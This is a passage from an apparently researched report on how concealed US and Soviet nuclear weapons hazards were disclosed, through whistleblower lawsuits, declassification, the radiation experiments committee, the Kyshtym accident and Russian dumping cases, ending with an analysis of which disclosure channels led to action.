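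The jurors wrote a report criticising the plant's operators and the government. The judge would not release it, but a Denver newspaper, Westword, published a leaked copy in September 1992. The judge released an edited version the following January. Jurors then spent years asking the courts to let them discuss what they had heard.

Plutonium work at Rocky Flats stopped for safety reasons in late 1989 and never resumed. The raid increased the pressure on DOE, but the end of the Cold War had also removed much of the need for new triggers.

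### Suing for fraud on the government's behalf

Jim Stone, an engineer whom Rockwell had laid off in 1986, had helped prompt the raid. In 1987 he took thousands of pages of documents to the FBI. In July 1989 he brought a *qui tam* suit, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf for fraud and receives a share of the money recovered.

These suits fall under the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 to punish dishonest suppliers to the Union Army. A company that defrauds the government must pay three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The whistleblower files the complaint under seal, so the government can investigate without alerting the company. The Justice Department then decides whether to join the case. If it joins, the whistleblower usually receives 15 to 25 per cent of the money recovered. If it declines, the whistleblower can continue alone and receive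 25 to 30 per cent of any recovery.

In a recent case at Hanford, Bradley Keever filed a sealed complaint about his employer, Hanford Mission Integration Solutions, in December 2021. The company paid $3.45 million in March 2026 and admitted charging DOE for excessive idle time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hanford Nuclear Site Contractor Agrees to Labor Fraud Settlement* (2026). Keever's share was $793,500, or 23 per cent, as the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business reported in *Hanford contractor pays $3.45 million to settle fraud allegations* (2026). That is far more than a worker receives from most retaliation claims.

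But Keever's case was about wasted money. The law pays people for exposing fraud, so a hazard qualifies only if the company lied about it to get paid. Walter Tamosaitis and Donna Busche, from Hanford's waste treatment plant, brought such a case with a colleague, alleging that Bechtel and URS had charged DOE for materials and testing that fell short of nuclear standards. The companies settled for $125 million in 2016 without admitting liability. The settlement also covered claims that Bechtel had spent federal money on lobbying, so the total does not reflect the safety problems alone.

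Stone's case also began with a hazard. Rockwell had been mixing toxic sludge from Rocky Flats' waste ponds with cement to make solid blocks called "pondcrete". In 1982 Stone had warned that the blocks would fail because of how the plant would pipe out the sludge. Many later turned soft and leaked. The government joined his suit in 1996, and in 1999 a jury found that Rockwell had made false claims about its handling of the waste. The company owed about $4.2 million after the damages were tripled.

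In *Rockwell International v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled six to two that Stone could have none of the reward. The law is meant to stop people from copying accusations out of a newspaper and claiming a reward, so when the facts are already public, a whistleblower has to be an "original source" with direct knowledge of them. News of the raid had come out a month before Stone sued. The fraud that the jury found took place in 1987 and 1988, after he had left, and the evidence at trial indicated that the blocks failed because they contained too little cement, not because of the pipes. In the majority's view, Stone had predicted the failure without direct knowledge of it, and had been wrong about the cause.

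The Court's reading fits the words of the law, but the result was harsh. Stone's information had helped the FBI obtain its warrant, and the publicity from the raid then counted against him, while the government kept the money. He could have avoided this by suing before the raid. In 2010 Congress relaxed the rule by dropping the requirement for direct knowledge. A whistleblower now needs only independent knowledge that adds something important to what is already public.

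### The Paducah workers

In June 1999, three workers at a uranium plant in Paducah, Kentucky, filed a sealed *qui tam* suit together with the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. They accused companies that had run the plant of hiding contamination from the government while collecting their fees. For years the plant had processed used uranium from reactors, which contained traces of plutonium. Many workers had never been told about the plutonium and had taken few precautions against it.

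The Washington Post reported the allegations that August. If everyone had respected the seal, the other workers at the plant might have waited years to learn what they had been handling. The government did not decide to join the suit until 2003.

The reaction was much quicker than the lawsuit. Bill Richardson, the Secretary of Energy, ordered an investigation and went to Paducah in September to apologise. For decades DOE had helped its contractors fight sick workers' claims, but it now supported paying them. In October 2000 Congress passed the Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act, which offered $150,000 and medical care to nuclear workers with certain illnesses. Most workers with cancer have to show that radiation at work was at least as likely as not to have caused it. Long-serving workers at Paducah and a few other sites are exempt if they have one of the listed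 cancers, because the plants' exposure records were too poor to show this.

The law also had other causes besides the suit. In July 1999 the Clinton administration had already proposed compensating workers made ill by beryllium, a toxic metal used in warheads. But Paducah gave supporters of a broader programme a new scandal and a group of workers who had clearly been deceived. Lockheed Martin settled the fraud suit for $5 million in 2016, by which time the compensation programme had paid out more than $10 billion.

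## Archives opened after the Cold War

Ranchers, reporters and grand jurors had to fight for nuclear records one case at a time, but around the end of the Cold War governments opened some of their files without a court order. In 1989 Soviet officials admitted that a tank of nuclear waste had exploded in the Urals 32 years earlier. In December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, the US Secretary of Energy, began releasing many of her department's secrets, and a presidential committee then identified nearly 4,000 radiation experiments on people. Both countries later became less open, as the United States withdrew some documents from public access and Russia prosecuted a former naval officer for helping to write about its nuclear submarines.

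### Opening whole collections

A FOIA request requires an outsider to know roughly what to ask for. In an official opening, the agency reviews its own files, releases what it judges safe and tells the public where to find it, so readers can come across documents they had no reason to think existed.

In the 1990s, DOE put 270,000 pages of declassified Hanford papers in an online database, about 14 times as many as it had released in 1986. Bowman dates this to 1994, but the DOE notice he cites is from December 1997. The database included a 1962 study that few requesters would have guessed was on file. The study considered whether to build an artificial lake for contaminated wastewater and concluded that the lake would cost more than discharging the water into the Columbia River.

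Disorganised records were often a bigger obstacle than secrecy. The Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), a guide to its search for records of experiments, estimates that the department and its contractors held 3.2 million cubic feet of paper. Most of the relevant records had never been secret, but nobody could find them because they were badly catalogued and scattered across the country. Each site had kept its files in its own way, and the National Archives had criticised the department in a 1988 review for failing to list its records.

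DOE's staff therefore began with "series" of records, groups of files that an office kept together for one purpose, such as its contracts or letters. They noted where each series was and what it covered, then used these descriptions to choose which boxes to open and which classified papers to review first. Keeping a document with its series also makes it easier to interpret, because the papers around it may show who asked for it and why. More than 200 people spent most of a year on this work. During 1994 they copied about 13,000 documents into a public collection.

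The weakness of this approach is that the agency controls the search. It can leave an embarrassing series of records until last, and an outsider who has never seen the files cannot easily tell.

### O'Leary's announcement

The declassification built on an August 1992 study by DOE's own classification staff, which had concluded that the department could declassify much of its information. O'Leary (1993) credits the study in *Openness*, her speech at the 7 December press conference.

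In 1993, the United States disclosed that it had carried out 204 underground nuclear tests without announcing them, about a fifth of all its tests. The unannounced tests took place between 1963 and 1990, and 34 of them released radiation into the atmosphere, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Reveals 204 Nuclear Tests, Plutonium Exposure* (1993). The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (1993) puts the number that released radiation at 36.

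The public already knew that some tests were secret, because the official list, *Announced United States Nuclear Tests*, stated that it left some out. But independent experts had estimated that there were only about 118. O'Leary said the tests had been kept secret to stop the Soviet Union from monitoring them. The new figure also worried some supporters of a complete test ban, because if the United States could hide so many explosions from modern instruments, other countries might be able to cheat.

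The announcement also prompted a small British disclosure. Hansard (1993), the record of Parliament, shows that a member of parliament asked the next day about Britain's own tests, and a defence minister replied that none had been secret. He added that a test in Nevada in September 1964 was missing from the lists because it had failed to produce a nuclear explosion.

O'Leary published about 80 per cent of the department's data on one type of fusion research and withheld the rest because it might help someone build a weapon. She also disclosed that the country had made 89 metric tons of plutonium for weapons, but not yet how much it had made each year, which people near the plants needed to know to work out their exposure. *New details on nuclear weapons program bared*, a report in Chemical and Engineering News, describes a second round of releases on 27 June 1994, which included the total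 production of weapons-grade uranium and the test of a bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium. Brookings' *Hazel O'Leary Does Us a Favor by Declassifying Data* points out that the Defense Department had approved her releases about the arsenal.

DOE had practical reasons to be open. It had to clean up its weapons plants and needed the cooperation of their neighbours, who had little reason to trust the department. O'Leary told reporters about a 1992 survey on the clean-up programme that ranked DOE's headquarters second to last for trust, ahead of only Congress. She also admitted that the department took an average of 18 months to answer a FOIA request, and said she wanted to cut this to three months within two years. But 32 million pages were still waiting for review.

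### The Advisory Committee's search

On 15 January 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. Its 14 members were all private citizens, and Ruth Faden, a medical ethicist, chaired it. Clinton asked the committee to investigate experiments on people between 1944 and 1974, and cases in which the government had deliberately released radiation for research. He also told federal agencies to give the committee any document that might help, even if it was secret.

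Finding the documents was harder than getting permission to read them. The agencies first looked for individual radiation experiments and found many, but usually only a few details of each. *The Agency Search Process and Other Methods of Inquiry*, part of the October 1994 interim report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, describes how the committee then asked agencies to look for the files of the headquarters offices that had planned and paid for the research, because these would explain the purpose of known experiments and lead to others. Many of these offices had changed their names or closed, so historians and archivists had to trace their files. Dozens of boxes might contain only a handful of useful documents.

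Searching several agencies at once also let the committee check one agency's answer against another's files. In April 1994 the CIA said it had found no evidence that it had sponsored radiation experiments, and no information about experiments by others. But papers from DOE and the Defense Department showed that the CIA had taken part in military panels discussing such experiments around 1950. The committee never found evidence that the CIA had carried out any itself. Still, someone who had sent a FOIA request only to the CIA would have had no easy way to check the answer it gave in 1994.

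Secrecy slowed the committee too. Six months after its first meeting, only Faden and six of her staff had even interim security clearances. Agencies promised to decide most declassification requests within three weeks. But the Defense Department still wanted to keep the planning and purpose of the Green Run at Hanford secret, 45 years after it took place, and DOE wanted to withhold many papers on some 250 releases of radioactive lanthanum at Los Alamos.

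The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* (1995) puts the final count at nearly 4,000 government-sponsored experiments. Edward Markey's staff had described 31 in 1986, and O'Leary had estimated about 800 in 1993. The number of known deliberate releases also rose, from the 13 GAO reported in late 1993 to several hundred.

These totals do not measure wrongdoing. Most of the experiments used small amounts of radioactive material as tracers, to follow a substance through the body, and probably did no physical harm. The total also depends on what counts as an experiment. The Department of Defense's *Results of DoD Human Radiation Experiments Records Search* explains that its staff often could not tell an experiment from ordinary treatment, so they deliberately included doubtful cases and began with about 2,600 projects and studies. For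 the great majority of the 4,000 experiments, the committee could not identify the subjects or their radiation doses, so it studied eight types of case in detail instead.

### Secret rules and the harm of secrecy

The opened files showed that officials had kept some of their ethical rules secret along with the experiments. In 1947 a medical board advising the AEC secretly named informed consent as a condition for declassifying secret experiments. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, the AEC then apparently used that condition as a reason to keep some experiments hidden. In 1953 Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson issued a top secret memo adopting a version of the Nuremberg Code, the principles for human research that came out of the trial of Nazi doctors. Because the rules were secret, patients could hardly use them to demand their rights.

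The committee thought the greatest harm from the experiments and releases might be the distrust they had caused. It judged that the radiation had probably done less physical harm than the secrecy and later dishonesty had done to individuals, communities and the government (quoted in American Institute of Physics, 1995). That seems reasonable for the tracer studies and the deliberate releases, but it is much less convincing for the uranium miners, whom the committee also studied. At least several hundred of them died of lung cancer after the government failed to warn them properly or have the mines ventilated.

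The committee also found that the government could still legally conduct secret research on people, in some circumstances without their informed consent. It recommended ending the exceptions to consent and having an independent panel with security clearances approve any secret research on people in advance.

### The dispute over apologies and payments

The committee recommended a personal apology and compensation for two groups. The first was people from whom the government had hidden information to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, if the secrecy had kept them from seeking redress. The second was people physically injured by experiments that could not have helped them medically, or by controversial procedures that doctors had presented as standard. Very few people qualified. They included the 18 plutonium patients and a person injected with zirconium, according to The Spokesman-Review. President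 Clinton accepted the recommendations on 3 October 1995 and apologised to the public on the government's behalf (Los Angeles Times, 1995).

Former subjects and people who had lived downwind of nuclear sites had obtained advance copies of the report and scheduled nine press conferences that day to criticise it. Egilman, Wallace and colleagues (1998), in *Ethical aerobics*, later argued that the committee had been inconsistent about who deserved compensation, made errors in estimating risk and invented excuses to avoid judging the researchers. Goodman, writing for the American Physical Society, was more sympathetic. He reported that the work was generally well received and that committee members had found it hard to agree on ethical judgements with such limited information.

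Missing records made the compensation rule harsher in practice. People in the first group had to show that officials had hidden information for the wrong reasons. The plutonium patients' families could rely on 1947 memos in which AEC officials worried about lawsuits, but someone whose file had disappeared might have been deceived in the same way and been unable to prove it.

People also disagreed about whether the government should trace former subjects. The committee said that citizens were entitled to know if they or a relative had taken part, and it published a guide to help them search the archives. At a workshop in February 1996, some participants objected to leaving so much of the work to the subjects. The Department of Energy acknowledged that many of the wrongs involved missing consent or poor disclosure but did not damage anyone's health. Even unharmed subjects could therefore have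 good reason to want to know. But the surviving records rarely named subjects, so the government could not have told most of them even if it had tried. The administration adopted most of the committee's recommendations and rejected a few, according to the Department of Energy's *Building Public Trust*.

### How declassification tightened

In April 1995 President Clinton signed an executive order that would automatically declassify most historically valuable records after 25 years. The order did not cover Restricted Data, which remained secret under the Atomic Energy Act. But some old Defense and State Department files contained stray pages of Restricted Data, and agencies were opening boxes of records in bulk.

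Congress responded in 1998 with the Kyl-Lott amendment, which required officials to check records page by page unless the records were highly unlikely to contain Restricted Data or related information about nuclear weapons. In 1999 Congress extended the checks to records already open to the public. By then O'Leary had left office, and suspicions of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos had made openness harder to defend.

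In 2006 the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published figures on the Department of Energy's review. The department had surveyed about 200 million pages at a cost of $22 million and withdrawn 6,640 of them, or about $3,300 per page withdrawn. That expense may be justified if one of those pages could help someone design a bomb. But officials were also blacking out the numbers of American missiles and bombers in Cold War documents, even though the Secretary of Defense had published those numbers in 1971.

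Other agencies were taking back documents unrelated to nuclear weapons. In December 2005 the historian Matthew Aid noticed that papers he had copied years earlier had disappeared from the open shelves of the National Archives, and the story became public in February 2006. The CIA, the Air Force and others had been removing records, partly under secret agreements with the Archives. Government auditors counted more than 25,000 withdrawn records and concluded that about a quarter of those they sampled should have stayed public. The Archives then promised to make no more secret agreements of this kind.

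DOE also tried to limit what its outside overseers could see. In May 2018 it issued an order on how its sites should deal with the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. Bowman describes how the board and several watchdog groups complained that the order appeared to reduce the board's access to plants and information.

### The explosion near Kyshtym

The Soviet Union made its first plutonium at Mayak, a secret plant in the southern Urals. On 29 September 1957 a tank of liquid waste exploded there after its cooling system failed and the waste dried out and overheated. Most of the radioactive material fell close to the tank, but the wind carried about 2 million curies north-east across farms, lakes and villages. Over the next two years the authorities moved more than 10,000 people away. The town that housed the plant's workers did not appear on public maps, so the accident was named after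 a nearby town, Kyshtym.

The first widely read account came from Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London. In November 1976 he mentioned the disaster in a New Scientist article about dissident scientists. A colleague had invited him in 1958 to do research in the contaminated area, and he assumed that Western experts already knew about the disaster. Sir John Hill, chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as "rubbish".

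Hill had some technical grounds for doubt, since Medvedev was writing from second-hand knowledge and described buried waste erupting like a volcano, which Hill thought impossible. But the British nuclear industry wanted to expand its reprocessing of used fuel, which produces the same kind of waste, so Hill had an interest in the story being false. A few weeks later Lev Tumerman, a scientist who had emigrated from the Soviet Union to Israel, said that when he drove through the area in 1960, signs told drivers to keep their windows closed and not to stop, and only the chimneys of the houses were left.

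The CIA had known about an accident for years. In 1977 it released heavily censored files in response to a FOIA request from a group founded by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader. The files included informants' reports of an explosion and of food shortages and evacuations in the region. Some of the secrecy was justified because the agency had to protect its informants, but critics suspected that it had also wanted to avoid frightening Americans about nuclear power. Whatever its reasons, the Soviet Union's main rival had kept quiet about a Soviet disaster for most of two decades, which shows that a government cannot be relied on to expose another government's nuclear hazards.

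### Reconstructing the accident from ecology papers

Scientific papers already available in libraries gave better evidence than the rumours and fragments from the CIA's informants. From the 1960s, Soviet ecologists had published studies of how radioactive strontium and caesium moved through soil, plants and animals. Censors did not let them say where the contamination was or how it had happened, and some of the papers implied that it was experimental. Medvedev analysed these studies in a book published in 1979. Three scientists at Oak Ridge, John Trabalka, Dean Eyman and Stanley Auerbach, published their own analysis in the journal Science in 1980.

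The papers described contaminated lakes covering several square kilometres, and one ecologist had caught large numbers of pike, a predator that needs a big lake. Nobody would contaminate that much water for an experiment. The plants and animals matched those of the southern Urals, and Medvedev found a paper in which the censor had missed a reference to the Chelyabinsk region. Some papers gave the number of years since the contamination, so readers could date it to 1957 or 1958.

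Fallout from a bomb contains similar amounts of radioactivity from strontium-90 and caesium-137, but the Urals samples contained far more from strontium. This suggested that the contamination was waste from a plutonium plant that had already extracted most of the caesium. The Oak Ridge team also compared Soviet maps from before and after the accident and found that the names of about 30 small communities had disappeared. They concluded that a major accident had happened in the winter of 1957 to 1958, and that outdated ways of storing waste and separating caesium could explain it.

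This method worked because the censors had removed the place and the cause but left in the measurements. It could not show exactly what had exploded or how many people had been harmed, and experts still disagreed about the main conclusion. In 1982 Diane Soran and Danny Stillman, analysts at Los Alamos, argued that there had been no single great explosion and that years of careless operation better explained the contamination.

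Soviet officials confirmed the explosion in June 1989 and gave technical details to an international meeting in Vienna that November. The Oak Ridge team had correctly identified the region and the type of waste, and its date was off by only a few months. The admission came during Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of greater openness, three years after the Chernobyl accident had made Soviet denials much less believable.

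### Dumping at sea and the Nikitin case

After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin asked his environmental adviser, Alexei Yablokov, to lead a commission on nuclear waste at sea. Its 1993 report revealed that the Soviet Union had been dumping waste in the Arctic and the Pacific since 1959, although it had told other countries it was not. The navy and the icebreaker fleet had sunk 16 reactors in the Arctic, some with fuel still inside. Yablokov estimated the radioactivity of all the waste at up to about 2.5 million curies when it was dumped. The International Atomic Energy Agency later lowered the figure for the Arctic reactors and fuel to about 1 million.

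The report did not stop the dumping. In October 1993 a Russian naval ship discharged about 900 tonnes of liquid waste into the Sea of Japan while Greenpeace filmed it. Japan protested, and Russia called off a second discharge. The following month, members of the main treaty on dumping at sea voted to ban all dumping of radioactive waste. Russia did not accept the ban until 2005.

Alexander Nikitin, a retired naval captain who had inspected nuclear safety for the Defence Ministry, helped the Norwegian environmental group Bellona write a report on the Northern Fleet's reactors and waste. In February 1996 the FSB, Russia's security service, arrested him for treason. He spent ten months in jail before his trial. Bellona said all his information came from public sources. Russia's constitution also gives people a right to reliable information about the environment. The prosecution relied partly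 on secret military decrees, some of which the ministry had issued after he worked on the report.

A court in St Petersburg acquitted Nikitin in December 1999, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in 2000. The acquittal was a rare defeat for the security service, but in 2001 a military court sentenced Grigory Pasko, a naval journalist who had reported on the navy's dumping in the Pacific, to four years in prison for treason. In 2023 Russia declared Bellona an "undesirable organisation", which makes it a crime to take part in the group's activities there.

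### What the files no longer held

Even a government that wants to open its archives can release only the records its officials made and kept. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments asked the Department of Energy (DOE) for the files of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) Intelligence Division, which probably covered deliberate releases of radiation and secret work for other agencies. DOE replied that the files no longer existed. According to the committee, staff had purged them in the 1970s and as late as 1989. DOE also could not find the 250 documents behind the AEC's 1974 reports on the plutonium injections.

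Other agencies' records had similar gaps. The Department of Veterans Affairs had kept confidential files in case veterans claimed compensation for radiation injuries, but could not say exactly what had been in them. When the Navy closed its radiation laboratory in San Francisco in 1969, staff threw out the library. Many of the laboratory's reports have since disappeared, according to the San Francisco Public Press's *Destroyed Records, Dying Witnesses Consign San Francisco Radiation Lab to Obscurity*.

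The committee thought most of these losses were routine, because federal law lets agencies destroy old records. The exceptions included files on MKULTRA, the CIA's secret programme of experiments on people, which the agency's director, Richard Helms, ordered destroyed in 1973. In many other cases the records of what officials had destroyed were also missing, so the committee could not tell routine disposal from a cover-up. It recommended that agencies keep a complete public record of the documents they destroy.

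Late disclosure also limits what a government can put right. By the time O'Leary said she wanted to inform the families of the 18 plutonium patients, all of the patients were dead.

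## Which channels worked

Disclosure came too late to help the plutonium patients, but Casey Ruud's audits became public while the Hanford plants he had criticised were still running. The table compares these two cases with six others, roughly in order of how long the hazard stayed hidden.

| Hazard | First source | Channels, in order | Disclosure lag | Official action | Cost to the discloser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
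| Plutonium injections, 1945–47 | Scientific reports | Newsletter, Congress, newspaper, DOE, presidential committee | About 30 years; over 46 for the first names | Apology and payments to families | None known; no insider came forward |
| Green Run at Hanford, 1949 | Hanford monitoring report | Records request, newspaper, further requests, GAO | 36 years | Health studies covering all Hanford's iodine releases | Threats to a reporter |
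| Waste explosion at Mayak, 1957 | Exiled scientist | Magazine, records request, published ecology papers, official admission | 19 years; almost 32 for the admission | Official confirmation | Public ridicule |
| Reactor incidents at Savannah River, 1957–85 | Du Pont memo | Leak, Congress, newspapers | 3 to 31 years | None clearly due to the memo | None known; the leaker stayed anonymous |
| Fallout and sheep deaths in Utah, 1953 | Ranchers and vets | Lawsuit, Congress, second lawsuit | About 26 years for the suppressed evidence | Compensation for residents in 1990 | The ranchers lost in court |
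| Illegal waste facilities at Rocky Flats | Engineer's documents and a 1986 DOE memo | FBI raid, court filing, newspapers | About 3 years from the memo | $18.5 million fine | No reward for the engineer, who had already lost his job |
| Unsafe practices at Hanford's plutonium plants, 1986 | Ruud's audits | Managers, leak, newspaper, DOE, Congress | 9 months at most from the audits | Temporary closure of both plants | Job loss and years of litigation |
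| Design problems at Hanford's waste treatment plant, 2010 | Walter Tamosaitis's list | Managers, safety board, Congress, court | Months from the list | Safety board investigation | Removal from the project, then a layoff |

### Working out the lags

The Green Run began on 2 December 1949. On 27 February 1986, more than 36 years later, DOE released the monitoring reports that revealed it. Doctors injected Elmer Allen in July 1947, and Eileen Welsome named him 46 years and four months later. The lag was longer for the patients injected in 1945. The incidents on the Savannah River list date from 1957 to 1985, so by the September 1988 hearing the public had waited three to 31 years to learn of them. Ruud carried out his audits in 1986 and the Seattle Times began its stories on 4 October that year, so the audits stayed hidden for about nine months at most, though the bad practices themselves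 may have been older.

These figures depend on what counts as disclosure. The public learned in 1986 that the Green Run had happened, but the Air Force did not release the study that had recommended disconnecting the filters until August 1992, almost 43 years after the event. The plutonium injections also have two lags in the table, because the newsletter that reported them in 1976 did not name the patients.

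The other two measures, depth and credibility, are harder to fit into a table. The government's records were the deepest and most credible. Zhores Medvedev's second-hand account of the Mayak disaster ranked lowest on both measures, although he was right that the disaster had happened. Ruud's audits covered only two plants, but in great detail.

### Hazards missing from the record

No list of concealed hazards can include those that are still secret, and there may be many. In 1993, GAO listed 13 planned releases of radiation and warned that there might have been more, because government records were so incomplete that its staff had also used private archives and interviews. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments later counted several hundred, so GAO had found at most about 5 per cent of them.

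The gaps also make recent disclosures look faster than they are. If someone hid a hazard in 2010 for as long as officials hid the Green Run, it would not become public until 2046. The table can only include hazards from 2010 that became public fairly quickly, so it cannot show that disclosure has become faster.

Famous cases are also unrepresentative of the known ones, because reporters and historians prefer disclosures with dramatic results. Walt Ford worked at the same waste treatment plant as Tamosaitis but is much less well known. The Labor Department found that he had unfairly lost his job in 2011 for raising safety concerns and that employers had since blacklisted him, according to Northwest News Network's *Hanford Contractors Defend Worksite Culture, Scrutinize Whistleblower* (2016). His lawyers said he had also lost his family home. Bechtel and URS replied that layoffs at the plant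 were common and many other workers lost their jobs at the same time.

The risk of speaking up is especially hard to estimate. The record leaves out most workers whose managers listened to them, which makes disclosure look more dangerous than it is, but it also leaves out people who lost their jobs and never complained. The engineer who told Karen Dorn Steele about the missing plutonium and the person who gave Robert Alvarez the Savannah River list both stayed anonymous, and neither is known to have suffered for it. Anonymity probably helped them, though two cases are too few to establish how often it works.

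### Are insiders the fastest?

In the table, insiders exposed current hazards within months, while records and archives revealed much older ones. Part of this difference is to be expected, because workers report what is happening around them and people reading old files mostly find old hazards. A fairer test is whether insiders told the public about the old hazards when they were new.

Insiders at Hanford did not make the hazards public, although some of them knew a great deal. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments describes how Karl Herde, a biologist at the site, visited farms in 1946 posing as an Agriculture Department specialist. Two security agents distracted the farmers while he measured radioactive iodine in their animals' thyroids. He described the visit years later in a letter to a historian. After the Green Run, Hanford's manager, Herbert Parker, told his superiors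 in a monthly report that his radiation safety staff would resist another such release. People living nearby did not learn of the Green Run for 36 years.

The public waited 18 years to learn that two fuel rods had melted at the Savannah River plant in 1970. But a newspaper reporter knew about the failed restart of the plant's P-reactor in August 1988 within about nine days, according to Peach's testimony for GAO.

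It is not clear who told the reporter, but by 1988 DOE had brought in safety experts from the NRC and the nuclear navy. Alvarez recalled that they were appalled by how the operators had ignored warnings. They had not spent their careers at the plant, so they probably found it easier to criticise.

Insiders can therefore expose hazards much faster than any other source, but only if they are willing to tell someone outside. For most of the Cold War, few people at the weapons plants were willing to. Records requests and archives are still needed to uncover hazards that insiders kept to themselves.

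### Combining channels

All eight disclosures used more than one channel, but so did unsuccessful ones, so this alone does not show that combining channels works. For example, Edward Markey's 1986 report on radiation experiments combined a congressional investigation, DOE's own documents and two news agencies, yet the government did little for seven years.

Combining channels was more useful when each participant supplied something the others lacked. Insiders knew where the problem was, documents made their claims believable, reporters brought public attention, and committees or agencies could demand an answer. These contributions did not have to come in a particular order. Ruud's case comes closest to the sequence of insider, document, newspaper and agency. At Savannah River the committee had the memo before the newspapers did, and at Rocky Flats the FBI came first. No insider pointed Welsome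 to the plutonium patients.

An insider can help even when the documents are already public. Physics Today's *Severe Accident Scenarios at Issue in DOE Plan to Restart Reactor* (1991) describes a letter the magazine received, probably from a nuclear engineer at Hanford. The writer listed nine problems with the Savannah River reactors and warned that they could explode. The magazine's staff did not know how seriously to take the letter, so they showed it to Richard Meserve, who had led the National Academy of Sciences' review of the reactors. He said the issues deserved attention. His committee's 1987 report had already made the most important points, though not always prominently.

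By then DOE had dealt with many of the nine problems and planned to run the first reactor at 30 per cent of normal power to make a meltdown less likely. But the letter gave the magazine specific questions to ask the plant's managers about risks that most readers of a long technical report could have missed.

### The power and the will to act

Disclosure led to action mainly when it reached someone who could stop work or pay compensation. This is almost true by definition, but it explains why some well-founded warnings had so little effect. In the years leading up to September 1988, GAO issued more than 30 reports and testimonies on DOE's nuclear weapons complex, many of which identified serious safety problems. But GAO could not close a plant, and DOE often continued as before. When DOE became alarmed about Ruud's audits, it closed two plants within days.

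However, having the power to act did not guarantee action. DOE could have looked for the plutonium patients' families after Markey asked it to in 1986, but it did not. In late 1986, two of the six consultants who reviewed Hanford's N Reactor recommended closing it permanently in the near future. The government refused on national security grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Officials were more willing to act when doing so also helped them. John Herrington wanted money to repair the weapons plants, and Hazel O'Leary needed the plants' neighbours to trust her department during the clean-up. Official support can also speed up compensation. Congress took 11 years after the fallout hearings to compensate people downwind of the Nevada tests. After the Paducah workers sued in June 1999, DOE supported paying sick nuclear workers, and Congress passed a law within 16 months of the lawsuit.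 The earlier law also served as a precedent, so DOE's support cannot explain the whole difference.

### Why the weapons plants closed

The closure of most of the weapons complex in the late 1980s, apparently the greatest success of disclosure, also had several other causes. James Thomas, the Hanford activist, gives the 1986 documents some of the credit, but the government had closed reactors before without any public scandal. Between 1964 and 1971 it shut Hanford's eight older reactors, largely because it had more plutonium than it needed.

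Chernobyl was one of these other causes. After the accident in April 1986, Herrington asked his staff and outside experts to review DOE's reactors. The N Reactor received special attention because, like the Soviet reactor, it used graphite and had no containment building.

The reactor was also old, and although DOE planned in December 1986 to close it for six months and spend $50 million on safety, it expected to have to retire the reactor as early as 1990 anyway, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl-Like Reactor in U.S. to Shut Down*. Cracks had already forced DOE to shut one of Savannah River's reactors in 1986. Physics Today cites a GAO estimate that operating the weapons plants safely would cost $15 billion to $25 billion.

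In November 1988 the Los Angeles Times reported that weapons production had almost stopped. It listed safety concerns at Savannah River, a contamination incident at Rocky Flats and a strike at the uranium plant at Fernald. The closures at Rocky Flats and Fernald had nothing to do with old reactors or secret files.

The end of the Cold War best explains why the plants stayed closed. In February 1988 Herrington told Congress that the country was "awash in plutonium", so it could manage without the N Reactor. But the warheads still needed new tritium, so the government tried much harder to keep the Savannah River reactors, despite the bad publicity. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1990) describes a plan to restart the first reactor in September 1990 and the other two by March 1991.

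Bad publicity was probably not enough to close the Savannah River reactors for good, since the government spent heavily trying to reopen them. *Savannah River Reactor to Stay Shut* (The Washington Post, 1993) reports that DOE had spent about $1.5 billion on K-reactor alone by 1993, and that as late as 1990 the administration had planned to build two new reactors for more than $8 billion. K-reactor ran briefly in 1992, and DOE abandoned it once the shrinking arsenal needed less tritium.

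Closures elsewhere followed the same pattern. In December 1991, Energy Secretary James Watkins announced that weapons production would end at major plants in Colorado, Florida and Ohio. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Build-Down* presented this as proof that the Cold War was over, but noted that several other sites had closed in the late 1980s after contamination became public.

The Soviet case suggests that many of the American reactors would have closed without the disclosures. *Critical Masses* (Whiteley, Pierce, Dalton and colleagues, 1999) studied public opinion and environmental activism around both Hanford and Mayak. Soviet citizens had no freedom of information law and no independent courts, yet their government shut Mayak's five plutonium-production reactors between 1987 and 1990. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, describes how both countries' weapons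 programmes changed after the Cold War as funding fell, nuclear testing ended and stockpiles shrank. The comparison is imperfect because Chernobyl and Gorbachev's policy of openness also gave Soviet critics more influence.

The thaw in the Cold War may also have made the disclosures more effective. Science for Democratic Action (2005), the newsletter of a research group critical of nuclear weapons, argues that public concern about the plants would once have died out quickly, but that reporters, Congress and the FBI took it more seriously as relations with the Soviet Union improved from the mid-1980s. War on the Rocks, a defence website, similarly attributes the pressure on Savannah River to both the fading rivalry and the scrutiny after Chernobyl.

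This is plausible for the raid on Rocky Flats, since the FBI would probably not have raided a bomb factory in the 1950s. It fits the earlier cases less well. DOE released the Hanford files two months before Chernobyl and more than three years before the Berlin Wall fell. Markey's report came out after Chernobyl and still attracted little attention.

Disclosure therefore had some effect on when plants stopped and on how much DOE had to repair before restarting them, but much less on their permanent closure. Even Ruud's audits led to only a temporary shutdown of PUREX, which later resumed work and ran until December 1988.

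### Alarm beyond the evidence

Disclosure can also frighten people more than the evidence justifies. Newspapers reported that P-reactor had been "out of control" in August 1988, which Peach denied at the hearing. Even Physics Today, a magazine for physicists, described the small rise in power as a sudden surge that took minutes to stop.

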